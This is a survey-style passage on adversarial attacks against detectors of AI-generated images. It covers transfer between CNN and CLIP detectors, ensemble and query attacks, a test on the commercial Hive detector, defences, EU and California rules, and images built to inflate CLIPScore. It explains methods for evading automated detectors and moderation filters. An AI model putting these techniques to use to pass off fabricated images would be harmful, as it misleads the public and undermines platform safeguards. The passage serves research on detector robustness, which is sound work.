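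When the researchers computed a perturbation on a CNN detector and tried it on a CLIP detector, or the reverse, the success rate stayed below 46% at the weaker strength and below 64% at the stronger. Perturbations usually transferred better within a family. Three CNN detectors shared most of their weaknesses, although one of them used a different network design from the other two. Perturbations from these three did not transfer well to the fourth CNN, which discards fine detail in its first layer. A detector's family is therefore only a rough guide to which other detectors the same perturbation will fool.

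*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division with other detectors and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Perturbations made against three CLIP-based detectors cut the AUROC of the other CLIP-based detectors by at least 78%, but cut the AUROC of two CNN detectors by at most 5.5%. A third CNN detector's AUROC fell by 22% to 52%, which again suggests that the boundary between CLIP-based and CNN detectors is not sharp.

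### Which parts of the image the detectors use

De Rosa and colleagues explain the poor transfer in terms of spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across large areas of a picture, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. They averaged the spectra of 1,000 perturbations for photographs and 1,000 for generated images. Perturbations against CNN detectors were strongest at medium and high frequencies, while those against CLIP detectors were concentrated at low and medium ones. A perturbation made for one family therefore has much of its strength at frequencies where the other family is less sensitive. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports the same division in general image classification.

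The spectra of the CLIP perturbations also had the shape of a cross, which comes from the way a vision transformer reads an image. It cuts the picture into square patches, 14 or 16 pixels wide in these detectors, and applies the same weights to each. The gradient, and with it the perturbation, therefore has a block structure. A uniform strip of $P$ pixels has a spectrum of size

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi P f)}{\sin(\pi f)}\right|,$$

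where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. This falls to zero at $f=1/P$, $2/P$ and so on, so for a patch of 14 pixels the first zero is at about 0.071. De Rosa and colleagues saw regularly spaced zeros of this kind along the horizontal and vertical axes. CNNs slide small filters across the whole image without cutting it up, and the spectra of their perturbations were about equally strong in all directions.

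The spectrum of a perturbation shows which frequencies make an attack effective, but the detector may rely on different ones to identify generated images. De Rosa and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on ordinary test images with the high frequencies removed. One CLIP detector reached its best performance with only the frequencies up to 0.2, while a comparable CNN detector needed frequencies up to 0.3 to reach a similar level.

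Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) showed in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* that detectors using CLIP features largely do not work by noticing implausible content, although researchers had often described the cues in those features as "semantic". The team turned photographs partway into noise and had Stable Diffusion regenerate them, producing copies with the same content. Detectors still gave many of the copies high scores for being generated. The team then took photographs whose copies a detector had flagged, and exchanged frequencies between each photograph and its copy. The detectors tended to call the hybrid generated if its low frequencies came from the copy, and real if they came from the photograph, even when all the fine detail came from the copy.

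One of the three detectors in this experiment used MetaCLIP 2, a newer CLIP-type encoder, and the other two used DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. All three responded mainly to low frequencies, so this behaviour doesn't depend on learning from captions. The experiment tested only copies made with one version of Stable Diffusion, and other generators may leave different traces.

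### Combining the two families

If CNN and CLIP detectors rely on different evidence, combining them should produce fewer mistakes than using either alone. In 2023, Cozzolino and colleagues combined them with a simple rule: an image counts as real only if both detectors classify it as real. Average accuracy rose from 73.1% for their CLIP detector alone to 80.5%, and AUROC rose from 89.4% to 93.0%. The accuracy gain was only about one percentage point on compressed and resized images, which retain little of the evidence the CNN uses.

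How much the rule helps under attack depends on which error the attacker wants. Someone spreading a fabricated scene wants a generated image to pass as real, while someone discrediting genuine evidence wants a photograph to be flagged as generated. De Rosa and colleagues measured the two errors separately, using perturbations made with the other family of detectors. CNN detectors were prone to accepting generated images as real, which the researchers consider the more dangerous error in practice. CLIP detectors were more prone to flagging real photographs as generated, but only when the perturbation was strong enough that the distortion was hard to ignore.

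The combined rule works like Croce and colleagues' pair of detectors for explicit images. It makes generated images harder to pass off as real but photographs easier to get flagged, because fooling one detector is enough to get a photograph flagged. A perturbation computed only on the CLIP detector will often fail to fool the CNN detector. But the limits of 46% and 64% combine both kinds of error, and CNN detectors are weaker on generated images, so the rule may protect less against generated images passing as real than these figures suggest. An attacker who knows both detectors can also target them together, and Eddoubi and colleagues found that perturbations computed on several detectors at once transfer between the two families.

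### Current generators and newer encoders

Early detectors do badly on recent images. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and paired them with photographs of similar subjects. It tested detectors as released, then retrained them on 5% of the collection. The table shows the percentage of images that four of these detectors and the paper's own detector, MAFDNet, classified correctly.

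| Detector | Photographs, as released | Generated images, as released | All images, as released | All images, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.9 | 78.5 |
| CNND | 96.2 | 9.4 | 52.8 | 84.8 |
| AIDE | 99.3 | 0.1 | 49.7 | 87.1 |
| LTD | 96.3 | 3.7 | 50.0 | 87.1 |
| MAFDNet | – | – | – | 88.5 |

CNND is a CNN detector of the kind Ojha and colleagues criticised in 2023, while AIDE and LTD date from 2025 and 2026. As released, all three still labelled almost everything as a photograph. UnivFD instead gave close to random answers for both photographs and AI-generated images. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this difference.

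Retraining reversed the ranking, putting CNND six points ahead of UnivFD. The training set included images from all 26 generators, so CNND, which could adapt fully, was able to learn their traces, while UnivFD could adjust only one layer. The appeal of frozen CLIP features was that they worked on generators missing from the training data, but that advantage no longer mattered in this part of the test. MAFDNet, the most accurate detector, detects irregularities in texture, colour and frequency. It has only about a million parameters, compared with more than 400 million for UnivFD.

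A frozen encoder with a linear layer can still work very well if the encoder is newer. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) trained such detectors on images from one old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested them on four collections from social media and internet forums. Average accuracy was 61.7% for UnivFD, 84.2% with MetaCLIP 2, 89.9% with Perception Encoder (another model trained on images and text) and 94.0% with DINOv3. The best specialised detector reached 85.0%.

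The averages hide a serious problem with false alarms. On one of the four collections, the MetaCLIP 2 detector caught 98% of generated images but recognised only 48% of the photographs, compared with 68% for Perception Encoder and 95% for DINOv3. For a service that labels users' pictures, this difference in false alarms matters more than the ten-point gap between the overall averages of MetaCLIP 2 and DINOv3.

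Zhou and colleagues attribute the progress mainly to training data. AI-generated pictures have been common on the web since 2023, so newer encoders were probably trained on many of them, sometimes with captions that identify them as generated. OpenAI's 2021 model was trained before then. The researchers could not train the same encoder with and without such pictures, so the explanation remains unproven. In the 2026 study by Cozzolino and colleagues, the newer encoders also performed well on images from two generators dated November 2025 and January 2026, so their success can't come only from training on images from the same generators. Perhaps training on images from older generators helps an encoder detect traces that newer generators also leave.

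Encoder size also affects detection. In that study, the average AUROC over ten generators was 84.9% for OpenCLIP, 96.9% for MetaCLIP 2 and 98.8% for the largest DINOv3 model, which has seven billion parameters. A much smaller DINOv3 model scored 94.1%, less than MetaCLIP 2, so the largest model's lead does not show that training without captions is better for this task.

A plain linear layer may also underuse what CLIP-type encoders have learned. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that Perception Encoder's features separated real from generated images more clearly than DINOv3's, even though a linear classifier did worse on them. The paper's method also uses the text encoder, with descriptions such as "a real photo" and "AI generated". Zhou and colleagues report that their detectors perform poorly when AI has altered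 only part of a photograph, a problem that better encoders have not solved.

### Attacks and defences since De Rosa

A detector that is accurate on new generators can still be vulnerable to perturbations. *Backbone is All You Need* (Musso, Battocchio et al., 2026) found that an attacker who knew only the public encoder could reduce a CLIP detector's AUROC from 88% to 0%, the same result as with full knowledge. The AUROC of a detector based on DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, fell less, from 83% to 49%.

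Adversarial training, which made CLIP much more robust in tests with explicit images, has had mixed results here. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, applied several versions of it to detectors including UnivFD. Accuracy stayed around 50% or lower with and without an attack, so the detectors no longer worked. A network trained in the same way to tell cats from dogs did not fail in this way. A plausible reason is that photographs and generated images differ only faintly, so a network that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore those differences.

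*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports a better outcome with FARE, which trains the encoder to keep its original embeddings when images are attacked, without using the labels "real" and "generated". The CLIP-based detector lost little accuracy on clean images and was much more accurate on attacked ones. The collapse may therefore depend on the training objective, although the two studies also used different encoders and data.

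Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence, TRIM, that needs no training. It uses the entropy of the detector's answer, a measure of uncertainty. If the detector gives a probability $p$ that an image is generated, the entropy is

$$H=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy $H$ is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ and 0.008 at $p=0.999$. Gradient-based attacks tended to produce extremely confident wrong answers, which have low entropy, while black-box attacks tended to stop close to the decision boundary, where entropy is high. TRIM therefore reverses the verdict if the entropy falls outside a set range. An attacker who knows this can aim for an ordinary level of confidence, so a second stage randomly blurs, crops and mirrors the image and reverses the verdict if the detector's answer changes a lot. According to Zhang and colleagues, TRIM outperformed the best earlier defence by 34% on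 ProGAN images and 29% on a broader collection.

Some detectors do not use a trained classifier. They have a generative model reconstruct the image and check how closely the result matches the original, since such models tend to reproduce generated images more closely than photographs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that adversarial perturbations defeat these detectors too.

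## Detectors facing uploaded images, and a commercial service

The attacks that fooled every detector in De Rosa and colleagues' study used the detector's own weights, and the images were not altered between the attack and the test. Someone posting a fabricated picture usually has a harder task, because platforms and detection companies rarely publish their detectors and many websites shrink and recompress uploads. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, measured how much these two obstacles protect detectors. Their current revision includes pictures that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated in 2025.

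### Four detectors and five attacks

Two of the four detectors, UnivFD and DRCT-CLIP, use CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. UnivFD adds a single trained layer to the frozen encoder. DRCT-CLIP was trained to distinguish photographs from copies that Stable Diffusion made by adding noise to the photographs and then removing it. The other two detectors, DRCT-ConvB and Corvi, use convolutional networks. DRCT-ConvB had the same kind of training as DRCT-CLIP.

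The researchers attacked 1,500 images, 500 from each of three collections. Half were photographs and half were generated. The generated images in the first collection came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and those in the third came from GPT-4o. Human viewers had mistaken all the generated images in the second, Chameleon, for photographs. Before any attack, the detectors were already unreliable on Chameleon, with a mean AUROC of 70.6%, compared with 98.0% on the first collection and 94.0% on the third.

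All five attacks had a budget of 8/255. They altered photographs as well as generated images and pushed each towards the wrong verdict.

- The single-model attack runs PGD on one detector and tries the result on another.
- The ensemble attack runs PGD on every detector except the target.
- The Diverse Input attack does the same but randomly resizes the image while computing the perturbation, as one of De Rosa and colleagues' attacks did.
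- The universal attack looks for one pattern that works on most images.
- The query attack needs no other detector. It sends the target up to 500 variants of an image and estimates the gradient from the answers.

Mavali and colleagues then simulated how images are processed online. Medium processing, which they consider closest to ordinary social media, shrinks the image and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50 out of 100. Severe processing blurs the image, shrinks it further, saves it at quality 20 and adds noise. The table gives the mean AUROC of the four detectors in percent. The first figure comes from the paper's main results, and the one in brackets is the average of the results for each collection in its appendix.

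| Attack | No processing | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 80.1 | 66.6 |
| Single model | 48.8 (48.8) | 57.6 (57.6) | 56.5 (56.5) |
| Ensemble | 0.1 (14.0) | 16.4 (42.7) | 50.0 (54.0) |
| Diverse Input | 0.0 (2.0) | 1.5 (8.7) | 28.2 (43.5) |
| Universal | 7.6 (36.8) | 41.0 (55.4) | 52.8 (55.1) |
| Query | 73.8 (64.9) | 65.7 (64.5) | 57.1 (57.1) |

The figures in the main results and the appendix should be identical, but they agree only for single-model attacks. The paper's text matches the appendix. For the three attacks computed on several detectors, the main results are much worse for the defender, and the whole difference comes from DRCT-CLIP, DRCT-ConvB and Corvi. Perhaps the researchers accidentally left these three detectors in the ensembles used to attack them, though that would not explain the mismatch in the query attack. The figures for UnivFD are the same in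 the main results and the appendix.

Either way, the strongest attack almost completely reverses the order in which the detectors rank images, and medium processing does little to correct this. The uncertainty matters more for severe processing, where the attacked detectors perform either clearly worse than chance or close to chance.

### An unknown detector with a known relative

Mavali and colleagues call their attacks black-box because the attacker never uses the target's weights. But when the target is UnivFD, the ensemble includes DRCT-CLIP, which uses the same type of CLIP encoder, and when the target is DRCT-CLIP, the ensemble includes UnivFD. The single-model attacks in the next table show how much attacking a detector with the same type of encoder helps. Each row names the detector used to compute the perturbation, and each column gives a target's AUROC in percent.

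| Computed on | UnivFD | DRCT-CLIP | DRCT-ConvB | Corvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.4 | 87.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| UnivFD | – | 7.5 | 58.5 | 63.3 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 18.0 | – | 16.4 | 60.9 |
| DRCT-ConvB | 80.5 | 62.3 | – | 76.4 |
| Corvi | 77.5 | 63.6 | 0.7 | – |

Perturbations from UnivFD cut DRCT-CLIP to 7.5%, while those from the two convolutional detectors cut it only to 62.3% and 63.6%. This fits the poor transfer between families that De Rosa and colleagues found. But not every pair follows this pattern. Perturbations from DRCT-CLIP worked very well on DRCT-ConvB, which shares its training method but not its encoder. Those from DRCT-ConvB hardly affected Corvi, although both are convolutional networks.

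A single-model attack therefore looks weak on average because the average mixes close relatives with strangers. An ensemble attack avoids having to choose. With $K$ available detectors $f_1,\dots,f_K$, it looks for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(f_k(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

The attacker doesn't need to know which of the $K$ detectors resembles the target, as long as one of them does. Averaging may also help because pixel changes that fool only one detector are partly cancelled by the other detectors' gradients, much like the coin tosses in the linear toy example, while changes that fool several detectors add up.

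Eddoubi and colleagues attacked each of seven detectors with perturbations computed on an ensemble of the other six, at a budget of 16/255, and the target's AUROC fell to between 2% and 36%. But for six of the seven targets, perturbations from a single well-matched detector did more damage than the ensemble did. In that study, the ensemble helped mainly because the attacker didn't have to identify which detector best matched the target. Averaging itself seems to have helped in Mavali and colleagues' test, where UnivFD fell to 18.0% under the best single-model attack and to zero under the ensemble.

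Eddoubi and colleagues also tested perturbations computed on all seven detectors against five that other teams had trained independently. Three of the five lost 20% to 25% of their AUROC, which left them at 56% to 67%, so their rankings did not invert. The other two lost 63% and 81%. This test is a better guide to what happens when the attacker has no detector closely related to the target, and it suggests that results such as UnivFD's apply mainly to detectors built on popular public encoders. Using an unusual detector therefore gives an operator some protection, but the two larger losses show that it isn't reliable.

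The query attack comes closest to the everyday meaning of black-box, and it reduced UnivFD's AUROC only from 91.4% to 66.2%. It also requires the attacker to send the service hundreds of versions of each image. A company can limit these queries, but it can't stop people from computing perturbations on their own computers using public models.

### What compression and resizing change

The UnivFD results show most clearly how processing affects an attack, because they aren't in dispute. After the plain ensemble attack, medium processing raised the detector's AUROC from 0.0% to 51.5%. After the Diverse Input attack, it raised the AUROC only from 0.1% to 6.0%. The Diverse Input attack adds random resizing, so an attacker who allows for some processing in advance can make the perturbation much more durable. The universal pattern was the most fragile. It cut UnivFD's AUROC to 28.6%, but medium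 processing restored it to 79.4%, compared with 89.5% for processed images with no attack.

Greater durability came with lower visible quality. The Diverse Input attack typically changed brightness by about 6.7 steps out of 255, compared with about 5 for the plain ensemble attack. Raising the perturbation budget made the images noticeably worse without a matching gain for most attacks.

Processing worsens detection even without an attack, so attacked images have to be compared with clean images processed the same way. Severe processing alone lowered the mean AUROC from 87.5% to 66.6%. Both convolutional detectors fell close to chance, while UnivFD lost less than two points. Mavali and colleagues conclude that CLIP-based detectors withstand processing better, which holds for severe processing. Under medium processing, however, DRCT-CLIP lost 14.5 points, more than either convolutional detector.

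An operator that can tolerate false alarms on only 5% of photographs would be even worse off than these averages suggest. At that false-alarm rate, the four detectors caught an average of 60% of clean generated images and 35% of those that had been severely processed but not attacked.

JPEG compression also makes detectors less accurate at a fixed threshold. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) kept each detector's decision rule fixed and compressed images from 20 sets of generated pictures. UnivFD's balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on photographs and on generated images, was 74.7% with the lightest compression and 64.8% at quality 30. The paper's own detector fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%, so such large losses are avoidable.

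Other studies disagree about how well perturbations survive, partly because their attacks have to meet different requirements. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) tested two attacks computed on the target detector. After JPEG compression at quality 75, shrinking or enlarging, the detectors on average still caught less than 3% of the attacked images. The attacks were generally weaker on other detectors. The paper also found that this compression alone reduced one detector's catch rate to nearly zero, so that detector's failure on compressed attacked images is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

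In *TIGA* (2026), by contrast, compression removed much of the effect of added perturbations. At JPEG quality 30, only 29% of PGD images still passed as real. TIGA's own attack changes the image during generation, and 97% of its images passed even at quality 10. The paper attributes this to the attack altering the image's content instead of adding a fine pattern on top. If that is right, compressing every upload before checking it would help against PGD but not against this kind of attack.

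*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* tested detectors without trained classifiers and found that light compression helped slightly as a defense. JPEG compression at quality 90 disturbed the adversarial perturbation more than the detector. With heavier compression, the damage to the detector outweighed the benefit.

An attacker can also make visible changes. Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, confined the changes to bands like those that carry the text in memes. Viewers might not find such a band suspicious, since people often add captions to pictures. The changes were computed to account for resizing, compression and screenshots. Detectors with an AUROC of about 99% on clean images did much worse on the altered ones and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

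Durable perturbations can also protect photographs from editing. *MIRAGE* (2026) adds them to people's own photographs so that the moderation in commercial image editors misclassifies the photographs as forbidden content and refuses to alter them. In a test on 48 images, most kinds of ordinary processing left the protection largely intact. The most damaging kind was cropping in the style of a social media preview, after which GPT-Image still refused 72% of the time. An attempt to remove the perturbation lowered GPT-Image's refusal rate to about 56%.

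### The test on Hive

Hive sells a detector whose workings it doesn't disclose. Mavali and colleagues submitted 200 images through its free web interface, 100 from the Stable Diffusion collection and 100 from Chameleon, using the Diverse Input attack computed on all four research detectors. These are averages over the two collections, in percent:

| Measure | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
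|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 98.9 | 86.8 | 76.6 |
| Accuracy | 95.5 | 79.5 | 70.4 |
| Generated images caught at 5% false alarms | 99.0 | 62.0 | 30.0 |

Hive was much better than the research detectors on clean images and also withstood the attack better. Its ranking did not invert, while the same kind of attack brought the research detectors close to zero. Mavali and colleagues told Hive about the results before publishing them, and the company confirmed them.

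The fall from 99% to 30% was measured with the threshold set to give 5% false alarms. The attack also altered the test photographs to make them look generated, so keeping false alarms at 5% required a much higher threshold, which let more generated images through. With Hive's suggested threshold of 0.9, the detector still caught 82.0% of the attacked Chameleon fakes at 8/255, but it correctly passed only 69.4% of the attacked photographs. On this collection, the attack was better at getting photographs flagged as generated than at hiding fakes.

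The smaller perturbation hid the Chameleon fakes better. At 4/255, Hive caught 72.0% of them, ten points fewer than at 8/255. Mavali and colleagues suggest that strong noise in high-resolution images resembles the traces that generators leave, so it makes fakes easier to detect. This is plausible, but if half of the 100 Chameleon images were generated, as in the main test, the difference is five images.

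Such perturbations have also affected Sightengine, another commercial detector besides Hive. Eddoubi and colleagues show one example, a generated picture that circulated widely in 2023 and briefly affected the stock market. Sightengine rated the original fake with 70% confidence, but rated it real with 91% confidence after the addition of a perturbation computed on Corvi's detector. This single example shows that such transfer is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

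### A more robust encoder

Mavali and colleagues also replaced UnivFD's encoder with versions of CLIP trained with FARE, which keeps embeddings stable under perturbations, and retrained only the final layer. They tested two versions, whose encoders were trained with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The paper's text gives higher AUROCs under the Diverse Input attack than its results table does (for example, 75.7% instead of 72.2% for the 4/255 version). The figures below are from the table.

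| Encoder | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, medium processing | Attacked, severe processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.4 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 88.3 | 60.5 | 75.7 | 72.8 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 84.4 | 72.2 | 77.2 | 74.5 |

The more robust version's AUROC is seven points lower on clean images and 72 points higher under attack. Medium processing now helps the defender, probably because it weakens the perturbation and what remains affects the new encoder less. The result also supports earlier evidence that FARE can protect a detector of generated images, although some other forms of adversarial training ruined such detectors.

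For an operator that must keep false alarms low, the more robust version of CLIP reduces detection of clean images by more than the AUROC suggests. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector caught 65.9% of clean generated images with ordinary CLIP and 54.4% with the more robust version. Under attack, the more robust version caught 29.7%.

The attack used against the new detectors was the same as before, computed on other models. Anyone can obtain the FARE encoders, so a real attacker could include one in the ensemble. The protection might then be much weaker, given how much including a closely related model helped against UnivFD.

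### Evidence from outside research

People alter images to get them past deployed filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo and found more than 4,000 explicit advertisements that had evaded at least one of four widely used detectors. The detectors included services from Google and Baidu, and 35.6% of these advertisements evaded all four. The advertisers used visible changes such as blur, coarse noise or the removal of colour. The changes did not need to be invisible, because the pictures only had to remain appealing enough to draw customers. More than 1,600 of the accounts that spread the images had been hijacked from legitimate users.

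Yuan and colleagues looked for these pictures by locating the people in each image and checking those regions separately. In an evaluation, their system found 85% of such advertisements, and 91% of its flags were correct. Rando and colleagues later suggested a similar approach for Stable Diffusion's safety checker.

Stimberg, Hazimeh and colleagues at Google described the same problem four years later in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023). They built a benchmark for it, writing that malicious actors obscure forbidden content to get it past automated filters. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) followed up a Reddit post claiming that a simple overlay could fool Hive, a detector of AI-generated images. The researchers tested the overlay on 105 generated images and found that it could change Hive's verdict. Two months later, Hive was harder to fool this way.

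All of these are improvised changes. There appears to be no public report of anyone outside research using a computed perturbation, like those Mavali and colleagues tested, against a deployed filter or detector. Yuan and colleagues knew of no such case in 2019 either. The security company Adversa AI claims in *AI Threat Detection* to have found a massive campaign of altered images aimed at content moderation, but this is a vendor's account without independent confirmation.

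The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody does this, because a successful perturbation is hard to see and a platform that passes the image has no reason to examine it. It might still be rare, since there are easier methods. An advertiser who doesn't mind visible noise has no need to compute a perturbation. Someone spreading fakes can use a recent generator, whose images most detectors in the AIGI-26 benchmark missed as released. If detectors improve enough to catch these easier methods, computed perturbations will become more attractive.

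### What the law requires of detection tools

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as this is technically feasible. The obligation has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

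The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how a provider can comply. Signing is voluntary. Signatories normally have to mark images in at least two ways, with digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and offer a tool that checks for these marks. The tool is free for most users.

The code requires marking and detection together to withstand compression, resizing, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attempts to remove, copy or modify the marks, and the code encourages limits on how often someone can query the tool. It sets no minimum success rate, and providers can test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

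Detectors such as UnivFD and Hive's look for unintended traces in an image rather than marks added on purpose. The code calls them forensic detectors and makes them an optional backup for images whose marks someone has stripped. It says they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's quality requirements. A signatory that offers one anyway must make its best efforts to match the state of the art, including on robustness, and may restrict the results to verified experts. The measurements by Mavali and colleagues support the code's caution about these detectors.

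California's rules are narrower. According to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), providers whose generators have more than a million monthly visitors or users must offer a free detection tool. The tool must let people assess whether the provider's own system created or altered an image, video or audio file, and must show any provenance data it finds. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) calls the required tools "effective", but the legislature's summary of the duty doesn't mention a standard of accuracy or resistance to attack. The first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that further duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027.

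Both sets of rules depend on the provider marking its images, or at least recognising them. Mavali and colleagues point out that a malicious user can run a custom generator or strip the marks before posting. A platform can then rely only on a forensic detector, and neither set of rules requires that detector to withstand a perturbation.

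## CLIPScore and images made to raise it

CLIPScore measures how well an image and a text match, and researchers use it to compare captioning systems and image generators. People who want their system to rank well therefore have a reason to raise its score. CLIP's weights are public, so it is easy to compute which pixel changes would raise the score. Several groups have made images that score far higher for a caption than images the caption accurately describes.

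### How the score works and how well it agrees with people

Before CLIPScore, most automatic metrics compared a machine-written caption with several captions that people had written for the same image. Collecting those is expensive, and such metrics mark down a good caption that happens to use different words. The metric that Hessel and colleagues proposed needs only the image $x$ and the caption $t$:

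$$\text{CLIPScore}(x,t)=2.5\cdot\max\big(\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)),\,0\big).$$

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog on a beach and the caption "a dog runs across the sand" a cosine similarity of 0.31. Its CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.31, or about 0.78. A caption about a cat on a sofa might have a cosine of 0.12 and score 0.30. A negative cosine would count as zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. A captioning system's score is the average over its captions. An ordinary graphics card can process about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute.

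The researchers measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is roughly the percentage of caption pairs that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the percentage they put in opposite orders. On 17,000 expert ratings of photo captions, CLIPScore reached 51.2. The best earlier metric in the comparison reached 50.1, and SPICE, an established metric that compares captions with human-written ones, reached 44.9. On a second collection, CLIPScore reached 53.8. It also gave the true caption a higher score 87.2% of the time when the alternative had one wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". To rule out memorisation, the researchers tested CLIPScore on 250 private photographs that had never been online, and the caption that most raters preferred got the best score in 86% of cases.

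The results were much worse for news photographs, whose captions name people and events that the picture alone can't confirm. CLIPScore matched human judgments 65% of the time, while an older metric with access to a reference caption did so 93% of the time. Hessel and colleagues advised against using CLIPScore for this task.

According to *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), CLIPScore was by 2023 the most common metric that needs no reference captions. The paper tested various metrics of this kind. Most had a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings, but none passed every check of whether the score falls when the description is damaged. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2025) still calls CLIPScore widely adopted, but objects that a single number with no indication of its uncertainty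 can mislead. It computes a range of scores instead, by hiding random parts of the image and caption.

CLIPScore makes errors even when nobody is trying to fool it. *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (Ahmadi and Agrawal, 2023) tested it on captions that a language model made from questions and answers about photographs. When a right and a wrong caption shared most of their words, CLIPScore failed to rank the right one higher in 46.34% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing and 15.4% for people. It preferred a negated caption to the correct one in 41.36% of cases, and failed to rank a correct caption above a shuffled version of itself in 34.32%. Nonsense could raise the score if it named something visible. "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the same sentence with the true answer, "brown", scored 0.405. Over all such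 captions, the nonsense versions averaged 0.526 and the true ones 0.501 (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1). Annotators found faults in 255 of 2,000 generated captions, so some of these errors come from the test itself, but too few to explain failure rates near 50%.

Researchers also used CLIPScore to evaluate image generators, keeping the text fixed and comparing images. Most of the original evidence doesn't cover this use. Hessel and colleagues mostly tested whether better captions for an ordinary picture get higher scores. Their results provide little evidence about how CLIPScore ranks strange pictures and none about how it ranks pictures optimised to score well.

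### Why an image can outscore every true match

Because of the modality gap between images and texts, even an image and a text that match usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that traced the gap to the design of the networks and found that CLIP's training task reinforces it. The gap matters little when CLIP compares ordinary images, because their embeddings are all on the same side of it. But it leaves the range from roughly 0.35 to 1 almost unused, and an image whose embedding crosses the gap can score in that range.

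A simple calculation shows that such an image could match many captions at once. Take $n$ text embeddings of length 1 and suppose that every two of them have the same cosine $c$. The vector that points in their average direction then has the same cosine with each of them:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}.$$

With ten text embeddings at right angles to each other, this value is 0.32, about as high as for a typical matching image and caption. But text embeddings cluster in their own region, so $c$ is likely to be well above zero, and with $c=0.3$ the value rises to 0.61. The embedding space therefore contains a vector that fits all ten captions about twice as well as the right picture fits any one of them. No normal photograph has such an embedding, but some other arrangement of pixels might.

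### One image for ten artworks

Freiberger and colleagues looked for one by maximising an image's lowest cosine with any caption on a list:

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(c_k)\big).$$

Using the lowest value keeps the search from producing an image that matches a few captions very well and the rest poorly. The first list had the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the Mona Lisa and Guernica. The artworks had cosines of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, while one unrecognisable image had a cosine of at least 0.54 with every title. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to a CLIPScore of 1.35, on a scale meant to end at 1.

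The researchers used three kinds of search. The first followed CLIP's gradients from a random start and produced the unrecognisable image. The second used PGD to alter an existing picture, which stayed recognisable but had visible artefacts. It had to change pixel values by up to 15 brightness steps out of 255, and limits of ten or less gave poor results. The third was a black-box search that used only the scores. It evaluated more than half a million candidates, so query limits on a service would make this search much harder.

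They then made new images for 25 random classes of ImageNet photographs. For each kind of search, the table shows the cosines with the ten artwork titles. It also shows the percentage of real photographs that scored lower than a single made image when both were scored against the photograph's class name.

| Search | Cosine with ten titles | 25 targeted classes | 975 other classes | Targeted classes, gap narrowed | Same, with a new image |
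|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, random start | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9 | 87.3 | 3.2 | 63.2 |
| PGD on a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8 | 88.6 | 1.9 | 44.6 |
| Black-box | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9 | 74.0 | 1.3 | 38.6 |

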